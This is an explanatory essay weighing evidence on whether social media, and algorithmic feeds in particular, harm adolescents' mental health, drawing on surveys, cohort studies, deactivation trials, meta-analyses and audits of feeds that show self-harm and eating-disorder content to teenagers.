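Most research on social media and adolescents measures hours of use, so it bears on whether using social media is harmful, regardless of how a platform orders its posts. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University and author of *The Anxious Generation*, argues that social media is a major cause of worse mental health among teenagers. His colleague Zach Rausch and the psychologist Jean Twenge agree. Other psychologists, including Candice Odgers, Amy Orben, Andrew Przybylski and Christopher Ferguson, find the evidence weak or mixed. Ferguson thinks the effect is about zero, while Orben treats it as unknown and is running a trial to measure it.

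In a chapter of *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026), Haidt and Rausch separate a "product safety question", whether ordinary use puts adolescents at substantially higher risk, from a "historical trends question", whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the later rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm. They think social media is unsafe and that it contributed substantially to the rise. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* (2026) notes that the two sides of the debate often address different questions, with one discussing safety and the other average effects across a population.

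Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide on the balance of probabilities, as in a civil trial. They argue that a mistaken restriction would only make children wait until 16 to open accounts, whereas wrongly judging social media safe would make millions ill. That is a reasonable way to choose a policy, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Children may also lose more by waiting than Haidt and Rausch allow. In a survey they cite, 52% of American teenagers said that what they saw on social media made them feel more accepted or supported through tough times.

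### Trends across countries

Adolescent mental health has clearly worsened in many rich countries. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* (Pickavance, O'Nions and colleagues, 2026) cites British medical records in which anxiety among girls aged 10 to 16 was 4.6 times as common in 2018 as in 2003, and 3.5 times as common among boys. Some of that increase may reflect a greater willingness to see a doctor. A repeated survey of Norwegian teenagers avoids this problem because they reported their symptoms directly. Between 2007 and 2018, the share with depressive symptoms above a set threshold rose by 60% among girls and 80% among boys.

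Trends can show whether adolescent mental health worsened as social media spread, but many things besides teenagers' phones changed in the 2010s. Comparing countries helps because social media reached nearly all of them. Haidt and Rausch cite PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories and rose significantly only in South Korea. Loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries and territories between 2012 and 2018.

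Findings differ in other chapters of the same volume. Helliwell and colleagues compare 2006–2010 with 2023–2025 and find that young people's wellbeing fell, both absolutely and relative to adults', only in Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In regions with about 90% of the world's population, under-25s either rate their lives more highly than before or have improved relative to older people. The two sets of figures cover different ages and periods, so both can be right. But a harmful cause that operates everywhere should not leave most of the world's young people better off, unless something else outweighed it or it does harm only in certain conditions.

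Helliwell and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation. Adolescents use social media in similar ways across countries, but heavy use goes with lower wellbeing mainly in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. In Latin America, young people use social media heavily and have high wellbeing. Helliwell and colleagues conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation for falling youth wellbeing in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but they also say that differences in use and in its links to wellbeing do not account for the large falls.

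Latin American data also provide rare, tentative evidence about the effects of algorithmic ranking. Use of platforms built for keeping in touch with people is associated with greater happiness, while heavy use of platforms with algorithmic feeds tends to be associated with lower happiness. These are only correlations, and the two kinds of platform also differ in their content and in who chooses them.

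### One correlation, two readings

Studies that survey adolescents once usually find that heavy social media users are more distressed than light users, but researchers disagree about whether the gap is large enough to matter.

Haidt and Rausch discuss a 2022 meta-analysis that critics often cite as evidence of no effect. In it, Jeff Hancock and colleagues combined the results of 226 studies and found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and a broad measure of wellbeing, but 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Haidt and Rausch argue that the broad measure hides the harm by mixing these conditions with things such as social wellbeing. They are right that a theory about depression should be tested on depression. Choosing outcomes and subgroups after seeing the results makes it easier to find a link, but anxiety and depression are the obvious choices here.

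A correlation of 0.13 between social media use and depression can seem tiny or alarming depending on how it is expressed. Its square is 0.017, so differences in use account for less than 2% of the variation in depression. But the same correlation is consistent with heavy users having twice the risk of light users. If use and depression scores both follow a bell curve, and 10% of all adolescents pass a threshold for depression, then about 14% of those whose use is 1.5 standard deviations above average would pass it, compared with about 7% of those 1.5 standard deviations below.

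Actual surveys show gaps of about this size. In a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. Among girls the ratio was 2.65, which Haidt and Rausch compare with 2.45 for sleeping less than seven hours a night and 1.22 for poverty. None of these ratios measures a causal effect, and late-night scrolling may be one reason heavy users sleep badly.

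The 2022 PISA survey of more than 270,000 adolescents suggests that the relationship between social media use and wellbeing is non-linear. Girls in Western Europe who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a point lower out of 10 than those who used it for less than an hour. Elsewhere, the gap was about half as large for girls and close to zero for boys. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026 complex global picture of social media and happiness* (2026), adolescents who used social media for less than an hour a day reported higher average wellbeing than those who didn't use it at all, perhaps because some non-users are isolated and others content.

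Pickavance and colleagues, including Orben, surveyed 8,466 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, a city in northern England, in 2023–24, and 5,399 of them answered questions about anxiety and depression. The median pupil reported 3.4 hours of social media a day. Each extra hour was associated with symptom scores about 1.2% higher, after adjustment for sex, ethnicity, poverty and several other traits. If that link were entirely causal, a limit of three hours a day would reduce the share of pupils with clinical-level symptoms from 10.7% to 9.5%, or 13 fewer pupils in a school of 1,000. A one-hour limit would reduce it to about 8.5%, so most of the pupils with such symptoms would still have them.

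The researchers stress that they can't show the link is causal. Unhappy teenagers may spend longer online, or family trouble may cause both. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health*, says the association nearly disappears once studies control for neuroticism and for conditions at home and at school. But such controls can remove part of a real effect, since a teenager whom social media has made anxious would score higher on neuroticism.

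Expert bodies have not settled whether social media use harms adolescent mental health. The US Surgeon General warned in 2023 that heavy and problematic use posed a "profound risk" to young people. *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026), a review by 14 academics for the British government's technology department (DSIT), found a small but consistent correlation and rated the ability to judge what causes it as "poor". Only one of the seven earlier reviews it examined was of high quality. Expert bodies may disagree partly because they use different sources. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports and found that they shared less than 1% of their sources.

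### Following the same adolescents

Cohort studies survey the same people repeatedly, so they can show whether changes in social media use come before or after changes in mental health. Odgers wrote in *Nature* that where such studies find a link, it is that distressed young people use social media more, or differently, not that social media use leads to distress. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support that claim, and they cite several that found the opposite. In one, which followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression. In another large American cohort, increases in use came before increases in depression, while earlier symptoms did not predict later use.

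The evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester for three school years and found that heavier social media use did not predict more mental health symptoms a year later. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that increased use may come before a decline in mental health, but that the link varies in strength and does not appear in some studies.

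Compulsive use may matter more to adolescent mental health than total screen time. In a 2025 study in *JAMA*, Yunyu Xiao and colleagues followed more than 4,000 American children from about the age of ten. Those whose use of social media or phones became increasingly addictive were roughly two to three times as likely to have suicidal thoughts or behaviour as those whose addictive use stayed low. Total screen time at the start did not predict these outcomes. The finding fits clinicians' concern about teenagers who cannot stop, but questionnaires on addictive use typically ask whether people go online to forget their problems, and a depressed teenager is likely to say yes. Some of the link could therefore arise because the measures of addictive use and of mental health partly capture the same distress.

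Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, reports on a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents. The study suggests that compulsive use and depressive symptoms reinforced each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, but it found no such cycle for anxiety. Such a cycle need not escalate. If a rise of 1 SD in either compulsive use or depressive symptoms raised the other by 0.1 SD a year later, that increase would in turn raise the first by only 0.01 SD the year after.

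Heavier social media use can precede depression without causing it. A girl who loses her friends in March may scroll more in April and become depressed in May, both because of that loss. Researchers can adjust for stable traits by comparing each person with their own past, but they can't adjust for events they didn't measure, such as a falling-out.

### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. This created a natural experiment, in which an event outside researchers' control changes some people's circumstances and not others'. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that did not yet have it.

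Suppose the share of distressed students rises from 20% to 25% at a college with Facebook and from 20% to 23% at one without. Researchers use the 3-point rise at the second college to estimate what would have happened at the first without Facebook, and attribute the other 2 points to Facebook. This assumes that the two colleges would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which researchers can check only indirectly. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations.

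This estimate includes effects that an experiment on scattered individuals would miss, because Facebook reached a whole campus at once. Students who never joined could still be affected if their friends spent less time together in person. But college students are older than most of the adolescents the dispute is about, and the site they joined was very different from today's and had no news feed. The study is some of the best evidence that social media can do harm, and it is also evidence that social media can do so without a ranking system.

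Other researchers have used the spread of fast broadband in a similar way. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after broadband arrived, particularly among young people and women. A study of England found worse wellbeing among adolescents, with the largest effects on those online for more than five hours a day. The only contrary study Haidt and Rausch found covers the United States from 2000 to 2008, when areas with broadband had fewer suicides, apparently because their economies improved. As this exception illustrates, the studies cannot fully separate the effects of social media from those of the jobs, games, films and pornography that broadband also brought.

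### Paying people to log off

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen people to stop using a platform and compare them with people who keep using it. The largest took place on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US presidential election, as part of the collaboration between academics and Meta that also tested changes to the feed. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform.

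A randomly chosen 27% of participants could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. Both groups knew they were in a study about quitting, which reduced the risk that people would report feeling better because they thought they should. At the end, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

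| Group | Improvement in the index |
|---|---|
| Facebook users | 0.060 SD |
| Instagram users | 0.041 SD |
| Women aged 18–24 on Instagram | 0.111 SD |

The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result is weaker, because it was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. The researchers had not planned the comparison that produced the figure for young women, and the differences between the four age-and-sex groups fell just short of significance, though the figure is consistent with widespread concern about Instagram. For Facebook, the benefit was larger among people over 35 than among younger people.

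Averaged across the two platforms and three feelings, the effect that Allcott and colleagues found is equivalent to 3.8% of people changing an answer by one step, such as from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". It is also between 15% and 22% of the effect of an average psychological intervention such as mindfulness training. This is modest for an individual but not trivial given how many people use social media.

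Participants in the experiment who gave up Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other phone apps, and those who gave up Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The experiment therefore did not compare social media with life offline. If the apps that replaced Instagram are equally bad for people, quitting Instagram alone would show no benefit, even though quitting all of them might.

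The study also compared estimates from ordinary correlational methods with its own experimental results. The correlational estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, because a correlation may understate the true effect as easily as exaggerate it.

Like most such experiments, it enrolled adults, lasted for weeks and removed individuals from a network that stayed online. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed it. Each of these limitations means the effect on adolescents could be larger than 0.04 SD. Haidt and Rausch cite research in which the correlation between use and distress was strongest at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys, and argue that years of heavy use during puberty could do lasting damage. A teenager who quits alone may also lose touch with friends, so removing individuals could understate the benefit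 of everyone quitting. None of this shows that the true effect is larger. It could also be smaller, because some effects of a short break might fade as people get used to it, and a teenager who depends on online friends could do worse without social media than the average adult.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Researchers also dispute what the smaller experiments show. Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero, which he said undermined the claim that cutting down on social media would improve adolescents' mental health. *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, a blog post, says that his design is invalid and that his own data contradict his conclusion. Haidt and Rausch prefer a later meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials with 5,544 participants. The table uses figures from their chapter, and positive numbers mean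 that people felt better after cutting down.

| Analysis | Outcome | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson's 27 studies | Mixed | 0.088 (95% interval −0.018 to 0.197) |
| The same data, breaks of under a week | Mixed | −0.175 |
| The same data, longer breaks | Mixed | 0.156 |
| The same data, clinical outcomes only | Anxiety, depression and similar | 0.22 |
| The later 32 trials | Depression | 0.19 |
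| The later 32 trials | Anxiety | 0.28 |
| The later 32 trials | Wellbeing | 0.22 |

The two camps disagree partly about which studies to count. Haidt and Rausch say that Ferguson included some studies that did not reduce social media use at all, and that studies of very short breaks mostly measure withdrawal symptoms, such as irritability and craving. That is plausible, and a one-day break is weak evidence about the effects of years of use. But Haidt and Rausch divided up the data after seeing Ferguson's result, which makes their subgroups less convincing than a planned comparison.

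The two analyses' results are also closer than the headlines suggest. Ferguson's interval runs up to 0.197 SD, so it does not rule out an effect as large as the 0.19 SD for depression in the later analysis. The interval also includes zero, so his study did not detect an effect, but that does not show there is none, and Ferguson went too far if, as the blog post reports, he announced that it showed "NO impact".

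A more serious problem for the later analysis is that its trials were small, averaging 173 people, or about 87 per group. With groups that small, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.15 SD. If researchers or journals tend to leave disappointing results unpublished, the published average will be too high. The participants also knew whether they had cut down, and many had presumably heard that social media was bad for them, so their expectations may have affected their answers. Meta raised this objection to its own unpublished 2020 experiment, in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The objection is valid even though the company had an interest in dismissing the result.

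The 2020 deactivation study enrolled more than five times as many people as the 32 trials combined and accounted more carefully for participants' expectations. It found that deactivating Facebook improved depression by 0.039 SD and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.026 SD, with smaller improvements in anxiety. The larger figure is about a fifth of the average improvement in depression in the small trials. Some of the difference could be real, because giving up one app is a smaller change than cutting down on all of them, but the small trials seem likely to overstate the benefit.

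Experiments with time limits on social media have had mixed results. *Social Media and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of the field, describes an influential trial by Hunt and colleagues in which a limit of about 30 minutes a day for three weeks reduced loneliness and depression. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four newer experiments with more than 870 young adults, who were told to keep to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Their mental health did not improve. Most of them also went over the limit, so the experiments test the effect of telling people to cut down better than the effect of actually doing so.

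People who are already distressed may gain more from cutting their social media use. Haidt and Rausch cite a trial of 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25, some of whom cut their use to an hour a day for three weeks. Depression and anxiety fell and sleep improved in the group that cut back, compared with those who carried on as usual. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) reports that frequent users with symptoms may benefit similarly. But a trial that enrols only distressed people cannot show that they gain more than others would, and Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between people who began in a better emotional state and those who began in a worse one.

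### Trials with adolescents

DSIT found no experiment that had reduced social media use among healthy adolescents and measured their mental health. Work from 2026 begins to address this gap. *Digital media balance and mental health* evaluates a school programme that slightly reduced psychological distress, but the programme also taught social and emotional skills, which could explain the benefit. *Social media intervention research 2026* describes the British government's pilots with 13- to 17-year-olds. Participants said in interviews that restrictions improved their sleep, mood and concentration, but these benefits were not measured against a comparison group.

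Dan Lewer and Amy Orben are leading a much stronger test in Bradford. *The IRL Trial* (2026), the official registration by Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust, describes a trial with about 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 10 to 12 schools. An app will limit some pupils to an hour of social media a day and block it from 9 pm to 7 am for six weeks. The others will have an app that only records their use. The main outcome is anxiety, and the trial is due to finish in May 2027.

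The researchers will assign whole year groups, so a pupil's classmates will cut down too. Pupils should therefore miss out on less than they would in an experiment on individuals, although their friends in other years and schools will stay online. The trial also won't separate the effect of the limit from that of the night-time block, because pupils will get both together.

Assigning whole year groups also makes the result less precise, because pupils in the same year resemble each other. With 2,250 independent pupils in each half, chance would typically produce a gap of 0.03 SD. If 2% (an invented but plausible figure) of the variation in anxiety lay between year groups of about 136 pupils, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.057 SD. The trial could then reliably detect an effect of about 0.16 SD, or a somewhat smaller one if the researchers adjust for pupils' initial scores.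 It could confirm a benefit as large as those in the small trials, but would probably miss an effect like Instagram's 0.041 SD.

### Small averages and serious harm

Whether a small average effect matters depends partly on how many people experience it. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* relays an argument from the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, that even 0.09 SD could add up to substantial harm across millions of young people. Haidt and Rausch estimate what would happen if everyone gained the 0.22 SD benefit from the trials. On a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and an SD of 7, where a score below 41 suggests depression, the share below 41 would fall from 7.7% to 5.0%, or by about a third.

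The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the assumed effect size. With Instagram's 0.041 SD, the share would fall only to 7.1%. The calculation also assumes that everyone benefits equally, which nobody has shown. The table drops that assumption and describes three hypothetical schools of 1,000 pupils. In each school, 100 pupils would pass a threshold for depression without social media, and social media worsens mental health by 0.04 SD on average.

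| Effect of social media | Average effect | Pupils past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All pupils 0.04 SD worse | 0.04 SD worse | 107 |
| 50 pupils 0.8 SD worse, the rest unaffected | 0.04 SD worse | 111 |
| 100 pupils 0.8 SD worse, 100 pupils 0.4 SD better, the rest unaffected | 0.04 SD worse | 116 |

In the first school, nobody would notice the change in any one pupil. In the second, 50 pupils suffer a harm large enough to move someone from the middle of the year to the bottom quarter. An experiment that reported only the average would give the same result for both schools. The spread of scores in the second school would be only about 1.5% wider than without social media, and even a study of several thousand people could miss that.

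So a small average effect doesn't rule out serious harm to vulnerable children, but it isn't evidence of such harm either, because it is equally consistent with the first school's view. Surveys can't settle the question. A quarter of American girls and 14% of boys say social media harms their mental health, and they may be right, but people often misjudge the causes of their moods.

To show that social media harms a minority of users, researchers would have to identify that minority by a trait measured beforehand, such as earlier self-harm or compulsive use, and then show in a randomised experiment that they respond differently from other users. This requires very large samples, which the platforms already have. DSIT suggests exploring rules that would make companies collect and share data on mood or wellbeing during their routine tests. If a test had a million users in each group, a trait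 shared by one user in a hundred would still give 10,000 people with that trait in each group. By chance alone, their average scores would typically differ by only about 0.014 standard deviations.

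## What feeds show to vulnerable teenagers

Two teenagers who each spend three hours a day on TikTok may see almost none of the same videos, so a study that measures only hours of use cannot distinguish their experiences. Critics propose that a feed could damage a teenager's mental health by repeatedly showing material about self-harm or eating disorders, inviting comparison with other people's bodies and lives, cutting into sleep, or encouraging compulsive use through autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications. Ranking most directly affects exposure and comparison because it determines what appears, whereas a teenager could also stay up late reading a reverse-chronological feed or a group chat.

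### How lingering becomes interest

A ranking system can fill a teenager's feed with distressing videos without measuring distress. Suppose a girl usually watches a video for 6 seconds but stays for 12 on one about feeling worthless. The server records 12 seconds whether she is moved, alarmed or appalled, and it does not record her mood afterwards. A model trained on such records predicts that she will watch similar videos for longer than others, so the system scores them higher.

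In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) isolated this effect on TikTok in January 2026. They ran 30 new accounts for a week, with 40 videos a day in the main feed. On the first day, every account searched for phrases about depression or loneliness. After that, the accounts differed only in how long they watched. A language model identified videos about mental health. Some accounts stayed on those for an extra 25 seconds, some skipped them and stayed on everything else, and some watched every video for about 7 seconds. No account liked a video or followed anyone.

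Mental health videos made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on them, 11–13% for accounts that skipped them and 16–20% for accounts that treated all videos alike. The lingering accounts were shown about 18 such videos a day, and the skipping accounts 4 or 5. At the watch times the researchers set, these videos took up nearly four-fifths of the lingering accounts' viewing time and about 3% of the skipping accounts' viewing time.

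The wording of the first search mattered much less. Accounts that had searched for help got more supportive videos than those that had expressed distress, but both got about as much mental health content overall and kept getting potentially harmful videos. Most of the potentially harmful videos offered glib positivity or encouraged self-diagnosis, while videos about suicide and self-harm were somewhat less common. The labels for harmful videos agreed only moderately with a human reviewer's, so the study's measure of the amount of mental health content is more reliable than its measure of the danger. The study also did not specifically simulate teenagers.

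*Risk exacerbation and harm pathways*, a campaign group's set of diagrams on the website of the British regulator Ofcom, describes how such a feed might do harm. A young person in poor mental health looks at material about depression or self-harm, and the recommender system shows them more of it. Their low mood leads them to interpret what they see more negatively, they dwell on it, and their risk of suicidal thoughts rises. In this hypothesis, selection and causation can both operate. The teenager's distress starts the cycle, and the dispute is over whether the extra exposure then makes the distress worse.

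### Accounts that pose as teenagers

Campaign groups have repeatedly tested what platforms recommend to accounts registered as teenagers. The main audits are the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Deadly by Design* (2022), Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) and *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), and the Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025). The foundation is a British charity set up by the father of Molly Russell, who died in 2017 aged 14. CARE's *Tik Tok and Instagram accused of targeting children* (2025) gives the number of videos in its audit.

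In December 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate published another report, *The Looks Trap*, about boys and "looksmaxxing", the pursuit of physical perfection by means that can include severe diets and unregulated drugs. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026) describes the report's method. The result in the last row of the table comes from Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026).

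| Audit | Accounts | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2022 | 8, aged 13, in four countries | Watched and liked videos on body image, mental health and eating disorders for 30 minutes | A video on body image or mental health every 39 seconds |
| Amnesty International, 2023 | 31, aged 13, in the US and Kenya | Rewatched videos with chosen tags, over ten hours | In a sample from accounts interested in mental health, potentially harmful videos rose from 17% in the first hour to 44% in the tenth |
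| Amnesty International, 2025 | 12, aged 13, in France | Replayed parts of a viewing history | When sad videos were 4.9% of the history, they were almost 13% of recommendations |
| Molly Rose Foundation, 2025 | Accounts of a supposed 15-year-old girl | Had already engaged with posts on suicide, self-harm and depression | 96% of 242 TikTok videos and 97% of 300 Instagram videos harmful |
| *The Looks Trap*, 2026 | 6, aged 13, in three countries | Paused on and liked videos about appearance and fitness for two hours | A quarter of recommended videos broke TikTok's own rules |

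Amnesty International's 2023 audit is the most informative of these because it had comparison groups. For US accounts that rewatched only mental health videos, such videos peaked at 40–55% of the feed. The share stayed below 10% for accounts that also rewatched videos about animals, comedy, travel and other general interests, and for accounts that showed no interest in mental health. The high concentration therefore depended on skipping nearly everything else. A teenager who lingers on both sad videos and football videos may get a much more varied feed. However, the audit had too few accounts for statistical tests, and TikTok shut down nine of the original 20 Kenyan accounts before they finished.

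The audit also gives limited support to the idea that feeds steadily escalate. Halfway through, some US accounts began to rewatch only videos with the most depressive tags. Their feeds then showed less mental health content, because for most of these accounts fewer than 1% of recommendations had such tags. In the 2025 audit, accounts that watched videos about self-harm were shown more of them, but the effect was weaker than for sad videos.

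Automated accounts may also understate the problem, because they recognise videos by tags, while a person responds to music, faces and captions. In 2025 an Amnesty researcher ran three accounts by hand, rewatching anything about sadness or mental health and skipping the rest. Within 20 minutes almost everything in their feeds was about mental health, and within three hours all three had shown videos expressing suicidal thoughts. TikTok had told European regulators that it breaks up clusters of content about sadness and hopelessness, but the researchers saw no sign of this.

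The headline percentages need careful interpretation because the audits define harm broadly. Amnesty International's "potentially harmful" category in 2023 included people describing their own depression without romanticising it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted recovery videos and healthy advice about weight loss. Broad definitions are defensible if the concern is the cumulative effect of such videos, but the totals include videos that do not encourage self-harm. The Molly Rose Foundation's figures come from accounts with an established interest in such material, so they show how far a feed can narrow but are weak evidence of what a typical 15-year-old sees.

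The pace of the audits is unusual too. If each of the six accounts in *The Looks Trap* scrolled for two hours, it saw about 1,130 posts. The median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day, according to research cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), so each account would have got through more than twelve days' viewing in that time. But the finding that self-harm content appeared within five minutes still holds, because at the same average pace it came among the first 50 or so posts, or about half a day's viewing for the median user.

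*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that such audits are hard to reproduce, that their results quickly go out of date, and that scripted accounts behave less diversely than real users. Scripted accounts also have no friends, don't need sleep, and can't become bored or depressed. Like the YouTube audits, these audits are best understood as tests of the product, since they don't measure its effect on real children.

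### What real teenagers see

Hedrih (2026) reports in *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content* that about one in three English secondary pupils surveyed had seen self-harm content online in the past month. Most had not looked for it, and it typically appeared in their feeds. This rules out deliberate searching as the main explanation, but pupils may still have influenced what their feeds showed them, for example by pausing on such a video.

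The Molly Rose Foundation's survey *Children's exposure to suicide, self-harm, depression and eating disorder content* (2025) covers six platforms. Newswav's *Half of girls exposed to harmful content online* reports that 68% of the surveyed children with low wellbeing saw high-risk content within a week. TikTok objected that the survey "generalises health and wellness content as inherently risky".

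Researchers led by Lizzy Winstone interviewed 27 British teenagers aged 14 to 19, who shared their TikTok and Instagram recommendations during the interviews. In the University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time*, the team reports that repetition often mattered more to the teenagers than any single post. Content that was supportive or enjoyable at first could become a burden when it kept coming. Many understood how the system worked but could not make the content stop. Tapping "Not interested" had little effect, upsetting topics came back, and disagreeing with a comment seemed to count as interest. Interviews with 27 people cannot establish how common this is, but they show, as the audits do not, that a teenager may be trying to leave a topic while their behaviour keeps it in their feed.

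The clearest measurements compare the feeds of vulnerable users with those of other users. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses a month of data from 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without, covering 1.03 million videos. According to the study's figures, as quoted in Psychology Perspective's *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, TikTok delivered 146% more appearance videos, 142% more exercise videos and 335% more dieting videos to people with eating disorders.

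A later review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, adds that people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to like or otherwise actively engage with dieting videos, which suggests that the system was responding to watch time. The two groups also spent about the same amount of time on TikTok, so a study that measured only hours would have found no difference between them.

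Meta found a similar pattern among teenagers on Instagram, according to an internal document described in Reuters' *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* (2025). The company surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year, then examined samples of what they had seen over three months.

| Share of posts seen | 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram | Other teenagers |
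|---|---|---|
| Posts focused on bodies or close to eating-disorder content | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All potentially distressing or mature content | 27% | 13.6% |

Instagram's rules allowed the body-focused posts, so better enforcement would not have removed them. Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the posts made teenagers feel bad or teenagers who already felt bad sought them out. In a Chinese-language summary of the story by 段, Meta spokesman Andy Stone replies that the research shows the company's commitment to understanding teenagers' experiences, and that the company is working to align what they see with the PG-13 film rating.

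### Exposure and comparison

A feed of idealised bodies gives a teenager a misleading standard, and when she pauses to compare herself with it, the feed shows her more of the same. The best causal evidence for this pathway comes from short experiments. In several studies that Griffiths and colleagues review, researchers showed young women TikTok videos about dieting or appearance, or videos promoting anorexia. Afterwards the women reported lower self-esteem and less satisfaction with their bodies. One study also found evidence that comparison explained the effect of fitness videos. Unlike surveys, these experiments establish that some videos can lower mood for a short time. But researchers rather than a recommender system chose the videos, and a brief fall in satisfaction does not show that the videos cause eating disorders.

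Evidence over longer periods is weak. A study of 229 Belgian girls over about nine months found no significant effect of TikTok use on body image, or of body image on TikTok use, but it was too small to detect modest effects. Another study followed 252 female undergraduates for nine weeks. Those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restricting food, and both their disordered eating and their engagement then increased. This is consistent with a cycle, but the analysis could not separate changes within each woman from lasting differences between women.

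Researchers could not ethically test the effects of self-harm content by showing more of it to distressed children, so they depend on correlations, interviews and individual cases. *'Falling down the rabbit hole'* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025), a study of people aged 18 to 25 with experience of disordered eating, notes that TikTok can help such people feel less alone, a benefit that a simple filter could remove. In a survey by Beat, a British eating-disorder charity, 77% thought online spaces could be positive for people with eating disorders. Some respondents described receiving harmful suggestions after using recovery accounts, which a system that matches topics would treat as similar to content about the illness.

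The most famous evidence about comparison comes from Instagram itself. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal slides from Facebook (now Meta). One from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Another, from March 2020, reported that 32% of teenage girls thought Instagram added to their unhappiness at times when they already felt bad about their bodies.

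These figures describe girls who already had the problem, though people often quote them as if they applied to all girls. If, hypothetically, 40% of girls felt bad about their bodies, 32% of that group would be about 13% of all girls. Facebook correctly replied that the results reflected participants' subjective perceptions and that the method could not evaluate causal claims. For the same reason, the slides cannot show that Instagram is safe. They are mainly useful as evidence of what users had told the company by 2020.

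### Sleep and compulsive use

Social media can reduce teenagers' sleep by taking up time they would otherwise spend asleep, waking them with notifications, or upsetting them just before bed. The strongest evidence is the trial, cited by Haidt and Rausch, in which distressed young people slept better after cutting their social media use to an hour a day. The trial limited total use, so its result would apply equally to a chronological feed. Ranking contributes to lost sleep to the extent that it lengthens sessions. In the 2020 election experiments, adults with a reverse-chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform. If teenagers responded similarly on every app, the median Bradford pupil's 3.4 hours a day would fall by about 40 minutes. Nobody knows how much of that time pupils would spend asleep, since people who gave up Instagram in 2020 spent the time on other apps.

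Autoplay and endless scrolling encourage compulsive use by removing the moments at which a person would decide whether to continue. TikTok starts playing when the app opens, the average video lasts about 30 seconds, and a swipe brings up the next. Notifications prompt people to start new sessions. In a poll of 1,000 French people aged 13 to 25 for Amnesty International, more than eight in ten said they spent too much time on social media, though they didn't have to act on their answers. The result is consistent with Allcott and colleagues' estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of adults' use.

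In Griffiths and colleagues' TikTok data, people with eating disorders found it substantially harder to stop using the app than others did, despite spending no more time on it. Compulsion may therefore depend on what the feed contains as well as how long someone uses it. But people with eating disorders may find many things harder to stop, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of autoplay or any other feature. A company could easily test each feature by switching off autoplay for one random group and night-time notifications for another. A proposed settlement would give under-18s on Meta's apps the option of a non-personalised feed, according to AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control*.

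### Project Mercury

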